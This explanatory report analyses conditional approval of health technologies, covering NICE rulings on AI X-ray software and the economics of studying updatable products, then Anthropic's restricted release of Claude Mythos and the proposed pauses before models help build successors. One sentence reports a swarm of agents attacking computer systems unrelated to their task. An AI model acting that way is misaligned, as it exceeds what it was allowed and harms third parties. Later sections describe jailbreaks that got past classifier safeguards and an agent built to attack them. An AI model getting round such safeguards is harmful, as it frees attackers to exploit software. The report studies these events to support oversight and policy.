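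Often nobody has both the duty and the money to run the study. NICE can only request one, and a company with the money may prefer not to know the result. The multiple sclerosis scheme avoided this problem because the Department of Health and the four companies split the central costs equally, but it had problems with control of the data. When the contract came up for renewal, the university team that had set up the study did not bid, because it disliked the terms on data access and publication rights, and a commercial research firm took over.

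### What patients and doctors got out of it

The scheme can reasonably be defended. Without it, NICE's refusal would have stood, and access to a drug that turned out to slow the disease would again have depended on where patients lived. The scheme also brought specialist nurses and a national network of clinics. By Barham's account, however, only about 40% of eligible patients in the UK were receiving these drugs in 2014.

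Palace and colleagues also reported long-term results that no ordinary trial would have produced, with at least nine years of data for 77% of the patients in their main analysis. The finding that the treatment effect fades has raised the question of whether some patients could safely stop treatment. Monitoring cost only around 1% of what the NHS spent on the drugs. In the US, the FDA or the companies had reached a final decision on 85% of those 46 cancer approvals. For patients with no good alternative, getting the drugs that worked a few years early is worth a great deal.

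Whether conditional approval was worthwhile in the British case depends on the price the NHS paid before 2018, and the discounts are confidential.

### Four conditions for a scheme that works

Most of the problems in these cases were foreseeable, and an agency can address them before approval, while the company still needs its consent. The agency should settle which study will be done, when it is due, who will pay for it and what will happen by default if the evidence does not arrive.

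A promise to collect data is too vague. The agency needs to know the study design, the outcome to be measured and, above all, the comparison group, and it needs to have tested the comparison on existing data. The problems with the Ontario records were discovered only after thousands of patients had joined. Since the law changed at the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which also lets researchers recruit while patients still have a reason to join.

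The deadline for new evidence should come early enough for the answer to matter. For the angina machine, most of the value of research disappeared with delay. The deadline also has to be binding. France registers some medical devices for about three years and makes renewal depend on new evidence, so the company has to produce that evidence to keep its device registered.

Somebody independent should hold the data and publish the results, whoever pays. Pickin and colleagues made that a condition of their support for risk sharing. Drummond and colleagues suggest bringing later, equivalent products into an existing scheme, which would also stop their makers from getting the evidence without paying for it.

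The most important term of a conditional approval is its default, which has to apply when the evidence is unusable as well as when it is unfavourable. If the 2002 agreement had cut prices by a set amount until the researchers produced a sound comparison, the companies would have had a strong incentive to help produce one quickly. Towse and Fenwick suggest setting the cut to compensate the payer for the uncertainty that the missing study would have removed. However, a lower price protects the payer's budget, not the patient. Drummond and colleagues warn against accepting a lower price in place of evidence when the doubt is about whether a device works or is safe. In those cases, the default has to be that general use stops.

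## NICE's decisions on medical AI, and its 2026 report on frontier AI

Medical software often reaches NICE with much less evidence than a new drug does, and NICE runs a separate process, called early value assessment, for promising products that might meet a national need. A committee reviews the existing evidence and decides whether the NHS can use the product while the company gathers more evidence.

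In *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, who all work at NICE, counted 33 evaluations of AI and digital products since 2010, 28 of them through this early process. Of the 27 finished evaluations, 23 gave the NHS conditional or routine access to at least one product. The most common essential gap, found in 15 of the 27, was a lack of evidence that the product works better than ordinary care or keeps working for long enough. NICE reached opposite verdicts on two kinds of X-ray software.

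### Software that looks for fractures

In urgent care, a nurse or doctor usually reads an X-ray before a specialist does, and staff miss a fracture, or find it late, in roughly 3% to 10% of cases. Several companies sell software that marks suspected fractures on the image. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) allowed the NHS to use four products for two years while the companies gather evidence. It limited a fifth, qMSK, to research because nobody had compared staff reading X-rays with and without it.

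The committee had 16 studies, which typically found that staff using the software caught more fractures without raising more false alarms. Emergency doctors using BoneView caught 74% of fractures, against 61% without it. But none of the studies took place in a British urgent care centre, and in most of them staff read old images without seeing the patient or the notes. Unaided readers also did worse than the clinical experts expected, which probably exaggerates the benefit of the software.

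The assessors built a rough economic model, using a price of £1 per scan because some companies had not given a price. At £20,000 per QALY, three of the four permitted products had a positive net benefit on average, although most of the confidence intervals included zero. An agency that follows Claxton's 1999 rule would adopt those three products anyway. The committee thought that the model understated the harm of a missed fracture because it counted only a few weeks of pain.

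Set-up costs could range from £1,200 to £120,000 per centre, but adding £50,000 made little difference to the results, even when the assessors spread it over one year instead of five. NICE also told hospitals to allow for the coming review when they negotiate contracts, which limits irrecoverable costs. The clinical risk is low because a member of staff makes the treatment decision and a specialist later reviews the X-ray.

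The largest gaps in the evidence concerned accuracy in real urgent care, the consequences of missed fractures and how many patients staff refer to fracture clinics. The companies have to fill them with studies of everyday NHS use. Two studies of BoneView were already under way, but both use old images and cannot show what happens to patients after the diagnosis. Each company must confirm every year that the work is on schedule, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if it is not.

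These terms set the study, the deadline and the payer in advance, but the default is too weak, because "may withdraw" leaves the decision open. The two years end in January 2027, and NICE has not changed the recommendations so far.

### Software that looks for lung cancer

NICE's 2023 decision on chest X-ray software was much stricter. It covered people whose GP had referred them for an X-ray, most of whom do not have cancer. The committee considered 14 products and found no relevant evidence for 10. Eleven studies measured accuracy, all on old images. Only one clearly involved patients referred by a GP, and it tested the software without a human reader, a use none of the products was approved for. The committee could not tell whether the software would help, and the assessors could only sketch the structure of an economic model.

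NICE therefore confined the software to research. Hospitals already using it could continue, but only alongside a clinician's own review and as part of a proper evaluation.

The fracture and chest X-ray software both assist a human reader, but a mistake with the chest software does more harm. If software leads a nurse to overlook a broken wrist, a specialist will probably catch it within days or weeks. The chest X-ray software assists the specialist directly, so a missed cancer may go unnoticed until it has spread. A false alarm sends a healthy person for a CT scan, a more detailed kind of X-ray, in a service that already has long waits. The committee also had reasonable evidence of benefit for fractures and almost none for lung cancer.

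NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays* asks companies for a study of how accurately clinicians read X-rays with and without the software, a comparison of hospitals before and after installing it, and a survey of staff. NICE will not recommend a product until its company has filled the essential gaps in evidence. The before-and-after comparison is the weakest part of the plan, since waiting times can change for many reasons in the months around an installation. The multiple sclerosis scheme had a similar problem because it compared its patients with untreated patients from years earlier.

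Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) showed that a randomised trial was possible. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, they analysed 93,326 X-rays from five NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. Radiologists reported X-rays sooner on those days (a median of 34 hours, against 47), but patients did not get a CT scan (a median wait of 53 days either way) or a diagnosis any faster, probably because hospitals had too little capacity to act on the earlier reports. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use the software to reorder the queue for these patients.

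The trial did not settle whether the software helps radiologists to spot cancers, because the software was available on every day of the trial and randomisation changed only the order of the queue. In 53 of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, the software had flagged an X-ray that the radiologist had reported as normal. It also raised many false alarms.

The research-only recommendation still stands. NICE last reviewed it in February 2025, when it removed a product no longer sold in the UK, and will review the recommendation again if new evidence seems likely to change it. In February 2026 ministers referred the software to NICE for a new programme that funds selected technologies across the NHS, "subject to further evidence".

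In June the government announced £20 million to put chest X-ray software into every NHS trust in England by 2029. Half of the trusts already had it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) calls the technology "proven" and cites early data showing that radiologists analysed scans in four days, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. Unlike the trial, that comparison has no control group.

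The announcement does not strictly contradict NICE, whose verdict covers only patients referred by a GP. But if the NHS will buy the software whatever the studies find, the studies have no value for the decision to buy. They could still affect how hospitals use it.

### When the product changes after the study

In the fracture case, NICE also faced the possibility that its evidence came from an earlier version of a product, a problem it rarely has with drugs. Rayvolve, one of the four permitted products, had a negative net benefit in the assessors' model because the study it relied on found many false alarms. Its maker replied that the study had tested an outdated version. The committee looked at a more favourable study and accepted that the product might be good value.

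General-purpose models will make this problem much more common. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, February 2026) examined how NICE's methods would have to change. NICE funded the work but is not bound to accept it. The University of Sheffield's *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies ('Frontier AI')*, which describes the project, defines frontier AI by capability, much as this report defines "frontier model". Hill and colleagues instead count a product as frontier AI if its effects depend on how a hospital sets it up and can change meaningfully after installation.

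Their main example is an AI assistant that drafts notes and summarises histories inside a hospital's patient records. A fixed program that checks X-rays for one condition and answers yes or no would usually fall outside their definition.

Hill and colleagues describe three connected difficulties. First, the product is unstable, because its behaviour can change when the supplier updates the model, when someone rewrites its standing instructions or safety controls, or when the hospital connects it to different records. Second, these changes make evidence about the product go out of date in ordinary use. Evidence about drugs also ages as rival treatments and medical practice change, but the drug itself stays the same. Third, it can be unclear when a new version has begun, since many small changes may add up to a different product without a new version number.

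The third difficulty is where to set the threshold for a fresh review. If NICE sets it too low, suppliers have a reason to make changes quietly, and if too high, important changes escape scrutiny. Hill and colleagues add that NICE used to promise reviews of its drug guidance after a set period but seldom carried them out.

### What an update does to the value of a study

Suppose the invented drug from earlier is instead an AI tool with the same figures: 10,000 patients a year for five years, a 60% chance of gaining 0.3 QALY per patient and a 40% chance of losing 0.2. A two-year study settles whether patients gain or lose, but only for the version it tests. When the supplier replaces that version, the odds for the new one are again 60% and 40%. The table shows expected QALYs over the five years, before the cost of the study and assuming no second study.

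| Verdict | No update | Update after year 4 | Update after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Approval with research | 7,400 | 6,600 | 5,000 |
| Only in research | 5,400 | 4,600 | 3,000 |

An update after year four cuts the useful life of the result from three years to two, and the value of the study falls from 2,400 QALYs to 1,600. If approval would prevent the study, the agency has to choose between the first and last rows. Holding back is better by 400 QALYs without an update and worse by 400 with the year-four update. Once the £5 million cost of the study is counted, holding back is justified only if the result stays valid for at least about two years and nine months after the study reports. An update after year two makes the study worthless, because the version it tested is no longer in use.

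Smaller updates can also change which option is better. If the year-four update has an 80% chance of leaving the tool's effect unchanged and a 20% chance of returning it to the original odds, then, net of the study's cost, holding back changes from being 200 QALYs better to 40 QALYs worse.

If the supplier replaces the tool every year, only a quick study can help. A six-month study would be worth 400 QALYs over the half-year when its result applies, enough to justify spending £5 million on it if it runs alongside general use. If patients had to go without the tool during the study, they would lose 500 QALYs and the study would not be worth doing. Frequent updates therefore weaken the case for "only in research" and strengthen the case for short studies during general use, provided that such use does not prevent the studies.

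Real trials can be slower than this. The chest X-ray trial began in July 2023, and its results came out two years and eight months later, in March 2026. It tested a single version of one product, qXR 4.0, according to *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

The calculation assumes that the new version's prospects are no better than the old version's were before testing. Suppliers usually update a product to improve it, so the new version's prospects may be better. If so, the agency loses less when the old result expires, although it still does not know how well the new version works.

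### What Hill and colleagues recommend

Hill and colleagues made 12 recommendations, four of which deal directly with changes to a product or its use. They say NICE should tie its guidance to a particular version, set-up and use of a product, and list in advance the changes that always lead to a review, such as a new group of patients, more autonomy for the software, a major new connection to other systems or a change to its safety controls. Because nobody can list every change that might matter, problems in real use, such as new safety concerns or a clear rise in costs, should also lead to a review.

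The example shows why tying guidance to a specific version can be valuable. If the study finds that the tool works, keeping the tested version through year five gains 3,000 QALYs, compared with an expected 1,000 from an untested replacement. Refusing the update would be a mistake only if the agency expected the new version to gain more than 0.3 QALY per patient.

Suppliers should also submit a plan for future changes, modelled on the FDA's "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker of a medical device states what it expects to change, how it will test each change and what standard the device must still meet. In the example, a good plan makes it more likely that the old evidence still applies after an update. For products that change often, Hill and colleagues recommend conditional approval with continued monitoring and explicit criteria for stopping use. Such criteria would improve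 on the fracture guidance, which lets NICE withdraw but does not say what result would make it do so.

They also ranked all 12 recommendations by how easily NICE could adopt them:

| Feasibility | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| High, in the near term | Justify the choice of comparison; model costs and effects over the product's life; assess staff and software together; require clearer disclosure |
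| Moderate, after some development | Tie guidance to a version, with review triggers; test whether evidence applies in the NHS; use conditional approval with stop criteria; add a short AI checklist |
| Lower, in the longer term | Require a detailed specification of the system; require plans for future changes; count the full work of installing and maintaining it; build NICE's own expertise |

Hill and colleagues put none of the remedies for a changing product in their top group. They put a detailed product specification in the bottom group, although NICE can hardly tie its guidance to a version until it has one for that version. Monitoring is difficult for a similar reason. Suppliers and hospitals can both change a product without announcing a new version, and NICE does not run the systems on which it would have to detect the change.

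The recommendations rest mostly on reasoning and on experience with simpler products. Hill and colleagues reviewed 37 documents, nearly half of them guidance or policy papers, and found few real deployments of the kind of AI they were considering. They did not estimate what any of the remedies would cost or how much it would improve health.

### Public release and catastrophic harm

Hill and colleagues wrote for a body that advises one health service, and they assume that someone has proposed a specific use of AI in care. They do not consider whether a developer should release a general-purpose model to the public. If NICE refused to recommend a hospital assistant built on such a model, patients could still ask the same model about their symptoms at home. Under stop criteria, the NHS can likewise stop using a product but cannot withdraw the underlying model.

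The dangers Hill and colleagues discuss are convincing errors, staff who trust the software too much, mishandled patient data and mistakes that spread between connected systems. These can hurt many patients, but NICE can count the harm in QALYs and weigh it against the benefits to other patients. Hill and colleagues do not deal with catastrophic harm, and they have no method for assessing a small chance that a model helps someone cause mass deaths, mostly among people who never used the product.

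## Restricted release and recall: Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether to release Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that could do large-scale harm to people who never used it. The model is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker break in or cause a crash, and at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Defenders need the same skills to find and fix the flaws first. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

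### From vetted partners to the public

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They received up to $100 million of free use between them. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Automated monitors looked for misuse but did not block anything, so that defenders could work without interruption.

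Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview largely because of the model's hacking skills, although the company's safety policy did not require this. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its safety tests, Anthropic still rated catastrophic risks as low, including the risk that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used the model to scan open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated most serious. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

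On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for vetted users, but it adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each request for hacking, dangerous biology and a few other subjects. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

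### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

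Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its partners. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but US government testers also examined the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

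On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had promised to lift the remaining restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns. They lifted them on 30 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

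The controls lasted 18 days. The reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5, but defenders lost access to Mythos 5 too, and the first to regain it had gone without it for two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

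Access to the less restricted model then widened in steps. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security teams can apply. The current version, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted defenders and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that it still shares an underlying model with the public version, Fable 5.2.

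### OpenAI's restricted access

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026. On 7 May it announced a limited preview of a variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The Decoder reported that this variant refuses far fewer security requests and that only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use it. In June OpenAI let approved security companies build GPT-5.5, with its trusted-access permissions, into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

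OpenAI therefore restricted a set of permissions, while Anthropic at first restricted the whole model. OpenAI's approach gives the public the model's other abilities immediately, but preventing misuse depends on the safeguards in the public version. Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement when it released Fable 5. The US government also influenced these choices. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, too, had been asked to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

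### The April decision and the seven questions

Applying the seven questions from the angina case to Mythos Preview gives two results, because the answer to the first question, whether the technology looks like good value, depends on who the users are. It was probably good value for the partners, because they could repair the flaws the model found in their own code. Anthropic evidently expected a public release to do more harm than good until it had better safeguards, but it published no estimate of the harm or the benefits, and nobody else put a figure on the benefits. Its closest figure was a rough $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime. A general release that raised that cost by 1% for a year would have done $5 billion of damage.

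The release decision involved significant irrecoverable costs. These exclude the money spent on training, which was gone whatever Anthropic decided. If an attacker uses the model to write an exploit and Anthropic then withdraws the model, the attacker still has the exploit, which works until somebody fixes the software and users install the fix.

More research also looked worthwhile, and it did not require a general release. The main uncertainty was whether safeguards could stop misuse, and in April Anthropic planned to try new ones first on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would matter less. Its later tests suggest this order was sensible. Anthropic built an AI agent that attacks a model's safeguards and measured the share of short hacking tasks it could get each model to complete. The agent succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Fable 5 came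 out nine weeks after the April announcement, a short delay compared with the two or three years a typical drug trial takes.

The question of what will change with time alone matters more here than it did for the angina machine. The delay gave defenders time to repair software, and every repair reduced the harm a later release could do. The value-of-information calculation leaves this out because a drug does not become safer while researchers study it. It is hard to judge how much the delay achieved. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, but most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by late May remained unrepaired.

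The restricted release mainly disadvantaged defenders outside the programme. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, but BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) reported that only about 200 had access before Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) objected that AI companies were now helping to decide which defenders could have the best tools.

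The answers support withholding the model from the public while Anthropic developed and tested safeguards, but giving the partners access. NICE would not call the partners' access "only in research", because Project Glasswing had no comparison group and no outcome fixed in advance. Partners agreed to share what they learned "to the extent they're able". They had the model because it was useful to them, and they would have to pay for it once the free use ran out. Their access was adoption for a selected group, much like NICE's recommendation of clopidogrel only for patients at moderate to high risk, with some reporting added.

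Anthropic promised a public account within 90 days and published its first update after 45. The reporting was useful, but the partners' evidence covered how many flaws the model could find and how quickly people could fix them. The general release depended on whether safeguards would stop an attacker, which Anthropic studied separately.

### What was supposed to trigger wider release

In April, Anthropic said that before a wider release it needed safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. In May it wanted "far stronger safeguards" than any company had. Before 9 June, it had not announced a pass mark, a date or an outside body to judge the result.

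Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published with the release, set a rough standard for the models' classifiers. The company did not expect them to be perfect, but did expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic had run a public contest on an Opus model with similar safeguards, which drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most hacking tasks at once, and only two attempts succeeded on individual tasks. Contestants could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, so the contest probably overstated the strength of the safeguards.

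The UK government's AI Security Institute got further, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that produced answers to single hacking questions. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes make Fable 5 carry out several steps of a longer attack, but they could not reliably complete one. The Institute cautioned that it had too little time to measure how robust the safeguards were, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

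An agency would call this approval with research, since general use began while testing continued. Hill and colleagues recommend criteria for stopping when a product changes often, but this arrangement had none. Nobody had agreed beforehand what kind of jailbreak would justify a recall, so the government and Anthropic had to settle it while the models were off. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps.

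The other disagreement was about what to compare the model with. Anthropic compared the jailbroken Fable 5 with models already on sale and found no added danger, just as NICE compares a new drug with current care. This is the right comparison for a single decision, but over a series of decisions each release raises the baseline for the next, so the total risk can grow without any one release looking dangerous. The NHS had a similar problem when it judged newer multiple sclerosis drugs against older ones that it only assumed to be good value.

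After the recall, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Governments and developers could use the scale to agree in advance on when to recall a model, but the draft does not yet include criteria for a recall. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic commits only to start deploying countermeasures immediately.

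### Option value and the chance of a recall

Stephen Palmer and Peter Smith brought option value into health economics in *Incorporating option values into the economic evaluation of health care technologies* (2000). The idea comes from investment theory. A firm that can build a factory now or later, and cannot get its money back, should build now only if the expected profit exceeds the value of waiting to learn more. Palmer and Smith argued that the same applies to a treatment if adopting it is hard to reverse and the decision can wait.

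Investment models usually assume that uncertainty resolves as time passes. Simon Eckermann and Andrew Willan, in *The Option Value of Delay in Health Technology Assessment* (2008), observed that health agencies learn mainly when somebody runs a study. The option value of delay is therefore the expected value of sample information (EVSI) from the study that the delay makes possible. If adoption is irreversible, delay is better when the expected net benefit of sampling is positive.

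If adoption is reversible, the agency can also adopt the treatment while studying it. Eckermann and Willan showed that a cost of reversal makes this option less valuable. The agency reverses less often, because some disappointing results no longer justify the cost, and it gains less when it does reverse. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, a working paper on approval, pricing and research decisions, draws on both articles.

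For the hypothetical drug, approval with research was worth 7,400 QALYs if the agency would certainly withdraw it after a bad result, and 5,000 if it never would. With a probability *r* of withdrawal after a bad result, the expected total is

$$5{,}000 + 2{,}400\,r$$

Holding the drug back until the study results are available is worth 5,400 QALYs, so approval is better only if *r* is greater than one in six.

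| Chance of withdrawal after a bad result | Approval with research | Only in research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,400 |
| 1 in 6 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| 1 in 2 | 6,200 | 5,400 |
| 1 | 7,400 | 5,400 |

The one-in-six threshold is low because the drug looks like good value to begin with. If the drug has a 30% chance of success, approval with research is worth −2,500 + 4,200*r* QALYs, and holding back is worth 2,700. Even if withdrawal were certain (*r* = 1), approval with research would be worth only 1,700 QALYs, so holding back is always better.

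The speed of withdrawal matters too. In the original example, three years of use remain after the study reports, so a certain withdrawal that takes two and a half years is no better than a one-in-six chance of an immediate one. The FDA took about four years to withdraw Makena after its trial failed, and the drug in the example would be obsolete by then. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. A hosted model can be recalled much faster than a drug that doctors are used to prescribing.

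### What a recall cannot undo

The formula assumes that withdrawal is complete once it happens. It might not be, because money has already been spent, harm has already been done, copies cannot be recalled, or users have come to depend on the product.

Money is the least important of these for a hosted model. A recall wastes some of what customers paid to build their own products around the model. When Fable 5 was recalled in June, customers had used it for only three days and could switch to another Claude model. A business that had relied on it for two years would lose much more.

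Harm done before a recall counts for more. The drug calculation includes the harm to patients who take the drug before the study results are available, which is 4,000 QALYs if the drug is bad. If a bad drug also did damage that continued after withdrawal, approval with research would lose its advantage once that damage exceeded 5,000 QALYs, even if withdrawal were certain and immediate. An exploit that still works after the model is withdrawn does this kind of damage, so a fast recall is not enough to justify releasing a model with strong hacking skills. The developer also needs to detect misuse before many attackers get what they want. This is partly why Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

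Publishing a model's weights is close to the case where *r* is zero, because nobody can recall the copies. In the drug example, holding the drug back is better when *r* is zero, because nobody could act on the study's answer. It is also better when approval prevents the study, because then nobody learns the answer.

The Mythos case also shows that publishing a model's weights would remove safeguards that run outside the model. Fable 5's classifiers run separately on the provider's servers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so anyone who downloaded Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. Anthropic could offer the public a restricted version only because it kept the weights private. Keeping them private still carries some risk. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that the restricted release increased the incentive to steal them.

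Setting *r* at zero needs two qualifications. If the danger is bad advice, a study showing that the advice is bad still has value, because users of an open-weight model can stop using it. Attackers have no reason to stop. Also, some users value a model because nobody can take it away. The June order cut off every foreign customer of Fable 5, but would have had no effect on copies already downloaded. A hospital or government outside the United States might reasonably accept a somewhat weaker model for that security. This benefit belongs in the calculation, but a model that nobody can withdraw also makes a mistake permanent.

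Users' dependence can make a provider unwilling to withdraw a model, even when switching it off is easy. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025. After complaints from users, many of whom had become attached to the model's manner, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI had removed the model to make way for a newer one, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what a company would do after a bad safety finding. Still, such attachment lowers *r*, the probability that somebody will withdraw the product. In June the government made the decision, and few customers had come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. A recall might be harder after a year of use, and the design of a conditional release should allow for that.

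### Whether rivals make waiting pointless

A developer can object that restricting a model's release achieves little if a competitor is about to release something similar. By early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was already close. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show that either model was better.

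The objection has force for a product that looks beneficial on average. Suppose approval of the original drug cannot be reversed, so holding back is better by 400 QALYs. A rival then starts selling an equivalent drug, which patients will take whatever the agency decides. From then on, the agency's study protects nobody. Holding back is still better only if the rival takes at least four and a half of the five years to arrive. If it arrives within the first two, patients have waited and gained nothing from the study.

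The result is different for a product that looks harmful on average, as Mythos Preview did for general use. The drug with a 30% chance of success would lose 500 QALYs a year if approved. Holding it back avoids that loss every year until a rival arrives. An early rival reduces the benefit of waiting, but never makes waiting worse than release. If the rival's product also does harm, a second release does not undo that harm and may add to it.

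Project Glasswing also used the months before rivals could catch up to give defenders a head start. The sooner rivals were likely to catch up, the more urgent it was to give the model to more defenders. Some proposals would make such a head start a fixed waiting period before wider use.

Rivals also respond to one another. OpenAI limited its least restricted cyber model to vetted users a month after Anthropic restricted its own model. This made Anthropic's restriction more valuable than if OpenAI had released that model to everyone. If each company had assumed the other would release anyway, both might have released early.

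## Waiting before use: the proposed 14-, 60- and 90-day delays

Project Glasswing gave defenders a nine-week head start before the public got a similar model, but nobody had fixed its length in advance. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a fixed wait to address a different danger. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait.

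### Why wait at all

AI companies already use their models to write code and filter data for later models, which is called recursive self-improvement. In its extreme form, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, without anyone intervening or understanding the process. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. The waiting period would apply only to frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and a government agency could lengthen it.

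In September, Amodei had given his reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model pursues the aims its developers intend.

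Amodei also explained why a pause had made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one of at least six months. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have studied such behaviour in them. This is a value-of-information argument, in which a delay has value only if somebody learns something from it.

Anthropic's 14-day delay begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the delay, the company will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security staff may use it, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Amodei called the delay an experiment and said it might grow longer. It is much shorter than the one he recommends for everyone (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed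 limit' on AI*, 2026).

Anthropic took two other steps at the same time (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It postponed pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.

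### What happens while the model waits

Amodei's proposed law puts testing in separate provisions. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or outside organisations they license would test the models. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that auditors would also simulate cyberattacks to see how well a company protects its weights from theft. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

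The waiting period sets no standard that the model must meet before use. If the tests find no danger, the company may start using the model when the period ends. If they do find one, someone has to use the separate power to block the model, and under Anthropic's voluntary version that power belongs to Anthropic itself. Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, but for the wait before use it has promised only a number of days.

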